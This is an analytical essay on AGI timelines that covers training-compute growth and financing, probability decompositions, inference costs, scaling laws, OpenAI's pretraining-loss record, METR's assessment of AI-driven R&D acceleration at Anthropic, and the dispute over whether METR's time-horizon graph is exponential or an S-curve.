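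Growth has not been smooth either. Pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, had stopped growing quickly by 2025. The newsletter Transformer calls this a pause rather than a halt and gives two reasons for it: companies had run out of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A pretraining run of 10^27 operations would have taken at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips.

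Some signs point to a slowdown. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute, but Epoch AI expects them to reach their useful maximum of nine months around 2027. Without that contribution, training compute would grow about threefold a year, down from an average of fivefold since 2020. This alone would not prevent the 2030 run, because threefold annual growth from Grok 4 is still enough.

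The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out. On this view, repeating the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. A forecaster who expects AGI to need one more jump of that size should give much later dates if the jump does not come before about 2030.

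### Who pays

A 6 GW training run would be expensive but affordable. Anthropic's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns, cost $35 billion for 1.1 GW, and The Information reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, 6 GW of data centres would cost roughly $190 billion to $300 billion. In 2026, companies were already spending on AI chips and data centres at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year.

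Keeping total AI computing growing fourfold a year would be much harder. Computing performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, so spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold each year (4/1.49). From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current annual output. The leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips, since Anthropic and OpenAI together used only 15–20% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. Once they can no longer increase their share, Epoch AI thinks fourfold growth can continue only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It does not predict that AI progress would otherwise stop, because companies could still train better models with a fixed amount of compute.

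Investors have so far been willing to lend against future growth. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google-designed chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of that debt. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5% and is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google will cover part of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

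This is good evidence that money was available in the first half of 2026, but the guarantees also concentrate risk. Google and Broadcom profit when Anthropic uses more chips, and they would have to cover losses just when demand for those chips collapsed. The largest cloud companies also have less and less income to spare. In May, Epoch AI noted that capital spending was already taking up most of their operating profits. A month later, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

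Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and growing fourfold a year. Another year at that pace would bring it to about $160 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May, so it could cover that spending from revenue only if revenue also kept growing very quickly. Its chip leases run for five years, so the payments would continue even if growth stopped. Such long commitments are reasonable if exponential growth continues but could be ruinous if it ends soon.

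A financial crisis could stop the growth of training before any physical shortage does. It would probably delay AGI rather than rule it out, since the chips and data centres would still exist and new owners could buy them cheaply.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) reached a far more pessimistic conclusion by also considering what it would take to run AGI on a huge scale. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, at human cost or less, which they take to mean under $25 an hour. It must already be in wide use by 2043. Sanders had studied successors to the silicon transistor for his doctorate and worked at OpenAI, so this pessimism did not come from outsiders who thought little of AI.

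They list ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

- Somebody invents the algorithms (60%).
- AGIs learn faster than humans do (40%).
- The running cost falls below $25 an hour (16%).
- Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers (60%).
- Production of chips and power expands massively (46%).
- Neither regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) nor a severe depression (95%) derails progress.

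The product is

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.0040,

or 0.4%. The steps about running cost and about chips and power together have a probability of 7.4%. If both were certain, the answer would rise to 5.4%, so most readers who find 0.4% too low will also have to dispute the other steps.

The 16% for running cost depends heavily on how much computing AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take the human brain as their best guide and put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, close to Dettmers's 2015 figure, with four orders of magnitude of error either way. At the B200 prices used earlier, with each chip running at full speed for five years, that would cost about $45,000 to $450,000 an hour. Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 would cost about $9 an hour, so the chips of 2026 already meet the $25 limit. At the 20% of full speed that Dan Fu reported for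 training, it would cost $45, and computing per dollar would have to improve by less than one doubling to meet the limit. Joseph Carlsmith's range for the brain lay mostly below 10^18, which suggests that 16% is too low.

Multiplying many probabilities produces a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. The multiplication is valid if each probability assumes success at every earlier step. If the estimates only partly assume this, the product will be too low, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if AGI needs little computing, it will be cheap to run and need fewer new factories and power stations.

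The next table shows how much this could matter if the ten estimates are unconditional and there is a 20% chance that AGI is technically easy. The numbers in the last two columns are invented for illustration, but for each step their weighted average equals the original estimate.

| Step | Original estimate | If AGI is easy (20% chance) | If AGI is hard (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 95% | 51% |
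| Fast learning | 40% | 85% | 29% |
| Under $25 an hour | 16% | 70% | 2.5% |
| Robots | 60% | 90% | 53% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 90% | 35% |
| No derailment | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| All steps | 0.4% | 17% | 0.03% |

The overall probability becomes 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 0.03%, or about 3.5%, nearly nine times the original. If the steps were perfectly correlated, so that every easier step succeeded whenever the hardest one did, it would be 16%, the probability of the hardest step.

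Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did condition their estimates. They raised the risks of war and regulation because AGI would make both more likely, and they assumed much faster construction of factories than they otherwise expected. This is a fair defence for those steps, but 46% seems low for chips and power when the previous steps have already produced an AGI that costs less than $25 an hour to run. Raising it to 90% would roughly double the result, to 0.8%. The estimate of under 1% therefore reflects their doubts about learning speed, robots and political stability as well as a mistake in multiplication. They gave substantially higher odds for the years after 2043.

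### Are AI agents getting too expensive to run?

People already dispute how much existing AI systems cost to run. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every user, but pays for inference, the computing done when the model is used, on every task. If recent progress came mostly from spending more on inference, that progress will stop when AI costs as much as the people it replaces.

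The philosopher Toby Ord thinks recent AI gains may come mostly from letting models reason for longer, rather than from better training. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he attributes 4 percentage points of improvement on one set of competition mathematics problems to training and 45 to longer reasoning.

A second essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), applies the idea to METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. Ord divides the cost of a task by the hours a human would need and compares the resulting hourly rate with about $120 for a software engineer. He takes the costs from a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending.

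| Model | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Share of human cost | Hourly cost near its longest tasks | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | $0.40 | 0.3% | n/a | n/a |
| o3 (April 2025) | $40 | 33% | $350 | 290% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | $0.40 | 0.3% | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | $13 | 11% | $120 | 100% |

Ord found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He compares METR's trend to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical, and expects real uses of AI agents to lag further and further behind the trend. He calls the evidence moderate and notes that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may be several times too high.

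Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why the cost of a task can rise. An AI might do a longer task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it might use more computing relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to costing more than a person. If an old model does a one-hour task for $1 and a new one does an eight-hour task for $8, the cost has risen eightfold but is still less than 1% of an engineer's wage for the same work. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much more computing relative to human cost.

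Greenblatt's charts use invented data, so they illustrate his distinction but do not show that he is right. The distinction also does not refute Ord's main measure, because an hourly rate already accounts for the length of the task. The dispute depends on whether that rate rises from one generation of models to the next, which Ord did not plot against release dates. His figures show no clear rise. At its cheapest, Grok 4 cost the same per hour as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about a year older, and GPT-5 was cheaper than o3 near the limit of its abilities. Four models are too few to settle the matter, but they support Greenblatt slightly more than Ord.

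Ord's argument is stronger when applied to a developer pushing one model to its limit. Greenblatt gives an example of poor returns in which eight times the computing only doubles the length of task a model can complete. Each doubling then quadruples the model's cost relative to a human's. A model that starts at 0.3% of human cost would cost as much as a human after about four doublings, on tasks 17 times as long. Developers can use this method to get impressive results early, but they cannot repeat it many times.

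The computing shortage in 2026 somewhat supports Ord's concern. In April, *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages, and that every new customer added to the company's computing bill. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Serving customers also takes chips away from training, and the 2024 projection had assumed that companies would keep 80% of their chips for training.

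However, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, o3's $350 an hour would fall to $12, a tenth of the engineer's rate, in about a year and a half. Ord's argument therefore justifies adding only a year or two to a forecast of when AI will become affordable for a task it can already do, unless prices start to fall more slowly.

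## Diminishing returns: chess ratings, scaling laws and OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers may be able to keep multiplying their computing power until 2030, but that does not determine how much their models will improve. A common criticism of AGI forecasts is that exponential growth in inputs, such as computing power, produces only linear growth in ability. Each doubling of the input then adds the same amount of ability, so each equal gain requires twice as much additional input as the last, and progress stops when the input stops doubling. If this is right, forecasters should extend the curve for ability rather than the curve for computing power.

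### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, used chess to make this argument in a series of blog posts in 2018. Computers became exponentially faster over several decades, but the ratings of the best chess programs rose in a roughly straight line. Felten therefore doubted that exponential improvement in the ingredients of AI would lead to an intelligence explosion.

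Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how much computing power had contributed to progress in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, but linear gains in performance took exponential increases in computing power. Economists usually assume a power law instead, in which doubling the input multiplies the output by a constant factor.

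Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale. Chess uses the Elo system, in which a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

points per game, with a draw worth half a point. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Elo is therefore already a logarithmic scale. Suppose that each doubling of a computer's speed adds 60 points, close to a common rule of thumb among chess programmers. Making the computer a hundred times faster then adds about 400 points, which gives the program odds of ten to one against its old self. The odds grow as the square root of the computing power, so the same results are linear in ratings and a power law in odds.

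Neither scale is more correct, but AGI forecasters mainly want to know when the line will cross human level, and a straight line can cross it just as an exponential can. Chess programs passed the world champion in 1997 and kept improving. The best are now rated about 3,600 on lists of computer players, some 700 points above the highest rating any person has held. The human and computer lists are not strictly comparable, but if they were, the best human player would be expected to score one or two points in a hundred games against the best programs.

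Some measures also have a maximum, so performance on them cannot grow exponentially for long. The usual score for a predicted protein structure, for example, cannot exceed 100. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of about 92 in the field's standard contest, far above any earlier entry. The jump came mostly from a new design, so nobody could have foreseen it from a trend in computing power.

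### Thorstad and the rising cost of ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a more general case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which disputes the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it surpasses people by orders of magnitude. The claim requires growth to stay exponential or faster for a long time, and Thorstad thinks its supporters have offered far too little evidence for such an extraordinary assumption. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it.

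The best-known evidence on ideas is from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which found that the density of transistors on chips kept doubling about every two years only because the industry kept adding researchers. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

The equation used above for the complexity brake, dW/dt = c N W^a, shows what this means for self-improvement. Here W is knowledge, or in this case chip density, and N is research effort. Dividing both sides by W gives

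growth rate of W = c N W^(-d), where d = 1 - a.

The exponent d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research effort on chips grew by about 7% a year and density by about 35%, so d is roughly 0.07/0.35, or 0.2. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy give a d of around 3.

The researchers in these historical cases were people, and better chips did not automatically produce more of them, but better AI might automatically increase research effort. Suppose that research effort N is proportional to W^b, where W is the quality of AI. The growth rate is then proportional to W^(b-d), which rises over time if b is greater than d and falls if b is smaller. If AI research resembles chip design, even weak feedback would speed up progress. If it resembles the economy as a whole, research effort would have to grow faster than the cube of W for progress to speed up.

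Thorstad's evidence shows that d is above zero, which people who expect an intelligence explosion can accept. To refute them, he would have to show that d is larger than b, and nobody has measured either number well for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists, analyzes simple models of how AI may speed up its own development (METR, 2026).

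Bottlenecks could limit the feedback even if b is large. If AI makes 80% of the work of research ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged, research takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time, a speedup of only 3.6 times. Even infinitely fast AI would make research at most five times faster until somebody found a way to automate the remaining 20%.

Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion, but AGI does not require one. A reader could accept his argument and still expect AGI in the 2030s, if AI ability keeps rising steadily and human level is close enough.

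### What a scaling law predicts

For language models, researchers have measured diminishing returns directly. In pretraining, a model reads a huge body of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its loss is the average of -ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Scaling laws describe how this loss falls as training compute grows:

L = E + A C^(-a)

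L is the loss, C the training compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss, A C^(-a), is reducible.

To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/a). If a is 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million. Compute that grows fourfold a year would take ten years to increase that much.

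The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues fitted their curve without a floor E. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues included a floor and also trained their models on more data for their size. Their figures imply an exponent of about 0.15, roughly three times as large.

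| Compute multiplied by | Reducible loss left if a = 0.05 | Reducible loss left if a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 71% |
| 100 | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 13% |

With the larger exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the compute instead of a million times, an increase that takes a little over three years if compute grows fourfold annually. Returns diminish with either exponent. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the reducible loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so the absolute improvement gets smaller every year.

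### How a small fall in loss can matter

The main reply to the critics is that loss, like an Elo rating, is a poor measure of how much ability has changed. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy for any decent model to predict, such as a closing bracket or the end of a common phrase. A proof or a computer program may depend on a few tokens that took understanding to write, and a model that learns to predict those will hardly lower its average loss.

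Small gains in accuracy per step can also let a model complete much longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles that to 138 steps. The same arithmetic may help to explain the rapid growth of METR's time horizons.

This reply is plausible and leaves room for large gains, but it also makes forecasting harder. The standard forecast needs a threshold at which a model counts as AGI. If nobody knows which abilities come with which loss, forecasters cannot set that threshold, so they cannot say whether a future model will be AGI even if they can predict its loss.

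### OpenAI's loss record

Until recently, outsiders could test these arguments only on published research models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post with the loss record of the company's own models. The loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity, measures how well each pretrained model predicts text kept out of its training data, in this case OpenAI's own code.

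GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, which began to solve them one after another.

The loss fell unevenly between those points. Zvi notes that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better on this measure. The steep fall began with GPT-5.3. A forecaster using a scaling law with steadily growing compute would instead expect smaller improvements each year.

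The years of flat loss are a problem for anyone who treats loss as a measure of intelligence. AI improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, mostly because developers trained models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning does not lower the loss. In late 2025, a critic who had seen only the loss record could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that progress had stalled.

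The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 fits the reply to the critics much better. Over this small drop, the models went from struggling with competition problems to producing new mathematics. The difference per token also compounds over longer texts. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability about 3.3 million times higher, or e^(100 × 0.15), than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

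The timing does not prove that lower loss caused the mathematical results. Zvi points out that everything about AI models tends to get better over time, so any two measures will improve together. OpenAI was also improving the training that follows pretraining. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

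### Did OpenAI beat the scaling law?

Whether the steep fall refutes diminishing returns depends on E, the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which OpenAI has not been able to determine. The table shows how much more compute it would take to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with no improvement in methods, for three possible values of E.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Extra compute if a = 0.05 | Extra compute if a = 0.15 |
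|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 9,000 times | 21 times |
| 0.7 | 76 billion times | 4,200 times |

If E is 0.5 and a is 0.15, a training run 21 times the size of GPT-4's would be enough to produce the fall in loss. That is slightly smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training run, so scale alone could explain the fall. With the smaller exponent, the run would have to be nearly as large as the one Epoch AI thought possible in 2030, so OpenAI must have found much better methods. Better methods change the constants in the formula, so a developer can improve its models faster than any single scaling law predicts.

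OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This suggests that exponentially growing inputs still caused most of the acceleration. Pachocki conjectures that AI could make a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, as it did in mathematics, but he admits that pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

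How sharp the acceleration looks also depends on the comparison period. The years from 2022 through 2025 include the long flat stretch, when developers put much of their effort into reasoning and pretraining runs had stopped growing quickly. The loss fell by an average of nearly 0.06 a year over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. Part of the recent speed may therefore come from pretraining catching up after a pause, which is no reason to expect that speed to last.

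Toby Ord, whose work on the cost of AI agents appears above, suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Zvi, who reports this suspicion, doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it tested its models on a small amount of text. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, is another possible source of error, because OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a tokenizer that produces them raises the loss even if the model is just as good. The change could have hidden some progress in the flat stretch after GPT-4, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

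Some evidence suggests that the fall is real. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a second company has also reached a loss far below GPT-4's, the improvement is less likely to come from some peculiarity of OpenAI's training data.

Pachocki also proposes shared limits, based partly on loss, on how far companies may develop their models before they can monitor them better. He acknowledges that loss does not reflect advances made outside pretraining. A company could exploit this by leaving code out of pretraining, so that its model predicts code badly, and then teaching the model to program by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. According to Zvi, Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability to loss.

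The same weakness matters for forecasts because, if developers can raise ability without lowering loss, a lower limit on loss does not limit ability.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* tests for diminishing returns in AI ability itself. METR had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about fifteen key staff.

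METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Like Elo, the index estimates ability from successes and failures, so steady progress appears as a straight line. METR, as quoted by Zvi, reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

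METR had expected diminishing returns to prevent a clear acceleration. In a report that *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch) reproduces in German, METR explains that such an acceleration would be surprising because it would probably require a remarkable increase in inputs other than training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

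According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

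Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for an earlier model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company could still be moving only twice as fast. Making 55% of the work 12 times faster would cut the total time in half, because the remaining work would be the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

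METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within the next twelve months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

#### How far outsiders can check the result

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can examine the trend in the index, but they have to trust METR about the causes and the bottlenecks.

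The public part of the evidence has weaknesses too. AP reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend beyond well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, to messier work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate could instead be too low if Anthropic is still speeding up as it automates more research.

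Evidence from other companies' models is similar but suggests that the gains are uneven. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability had sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Progress on the fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not recently trained models for such conditions, so progress may have accelerated mainly on the kinds of tasks they targeted with reinforcement learning.

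#### Help from AI or more money?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute the acceleration to increased spending. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because money also pays for researchers, experiments, data and the compute that AI agents use. Even with diminishing returns, a company can double its pace for a while by increasing its inputs much faster than before.

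The two explanations overlap, since a company that spends more on AI agents gets more help from AI, but they have different implications for the next few years. If money is the main cause, Anthropic's finances will limit its progress, which will slow when its spending stops growing so fast. If better AI makes each dollar of research go further, progress could keep accelerating after spending levels off. Anthropic's spending has so far grown as its models improved, so the public data are not enough to separate the two effects.

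## The METR time-horizon graph: exponential or S-curve?

Many recent forecasts of AGI rely on a graph that METR first published in March 2025. It plots the length of the tasks that AI models can complete against the models' release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, and extending that line a few years predicts that models will complete tasks that take people months. In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that an S-curve fits the same points better and that the steepest growth was already over. Newer models soon rose far above that S-curve, but the dispute showed how much the shape of the graph depends on the choice of tasks and units.

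### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Its researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

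AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program marks the results. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-b(ln h - ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and b are fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the odds of success are simply h/t. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to this, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15, since 80% means odds of four to one. (This logistic describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths, whereas the disputed S-curve describes how h changes from one model to the next.)

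A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 as an example, when its horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

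Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h for 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was about five times shorter but doubled at the same rate. The researchers first measured only models from 2023 and 2024, then wrote 66 very short tasks so they could add models as weak as GPT-2. The older models fell close to the trend extended backward from the newer ones. This is decent evidence for an exponential, because the researchers saw a trend before they collected the data that could have contradicted it.

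The choice of people timed on the tasks affects the level of the trend line more than its slope. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to fix problems in METR's code. If every task length were wrong by a factor of ten, forecasts would shift by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at the original pace. Whether METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks resemble real work is a separate dispute.

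### Seven months, four months or three

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table shows the doubling time for each set of tasks.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
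| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row uses estimates from the old tasks for models released before 2023, because METR did not test those models again.

Horizons have grown faster since 2024 on both the old and new task sets, but the new tasks made the recent trend steeper. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had human timings, so the top of the graph, where a bend would first appear, depends heavily on estimates of how long people would take.

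### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had written that such a fit would put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper was dated.

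By METR's figures, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The fitted curve's inflection point is therefore at about 100 minutes. Because the inflection point is at half the ceiling, the curve levels off near 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for the bend. In their view, developers first improved base models by adding data and parameters until the cost became prohibitive. Training models to reason at length then produced a second wave of progress, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. They multiply the two abilities:

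h = g1 × base × (1 + g2 × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and g1 and g2 are constants. For models that do not reason, the bracket equals 1. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough of similar size, growth would then level off. Ge and colleagues leave others to judge whether such a breakthrough is likely.

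They support this explanation with a theorem about k technologies whose S-curves have inflection points evenly spaced in time:

f(x) = s(x - a) × s(x - 2a) × ... × s(x - ka), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)) and a is at least 2.

Before the first inflection point, every factor grows roughly like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx). Between the first and the last, the product is close to

e^(-(a/2)(k - x/a)^2),

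and after the last it stays between one quarter and 1. Ge and colleagues conclude that progress can look exponential until the final technology flattens.

The theorem fits METR's graph less well than this suggests. The middle formula is a parabola on a logarithmic scale, so growth slows throughout. With three technologies, the doubling time rises to one and a half times its original length once the first has levelled off, and to three times once the second has. METR's doubling times became shorter instead. Growth can speed up in the model that Ge and colleagues fitted, because it includes a reasoning term, added to 1, that raises the growth rate once reasoning is introduced, but the theorem leaves out this term.

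### Why minutes favour the S-curve

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's estimates. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
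| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The S-curve appears to fit better largely because the errors are measured in minutes. Suppose a curve gives twice the measured horizon for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It is wrong by 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and by 173 minutes for the newer model. Squaring makes the second error count about 1,000 times as much, so the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors would count equally.

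When error is measured in minutes, a curve can be badly wrong about older models and still have a small total error. An S-curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes that passes near the points for 2024 and 2025 gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute. METR measured 5.4 minutes, so the curve is off by a factor of more than five, but this adds only about five minutes of error.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the curves in minutes is unfair to METR's exponential, because METR fitted it on a logarithmic scale. They also acknowledge that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them, and that their two-part models have more parameters than the exponential.

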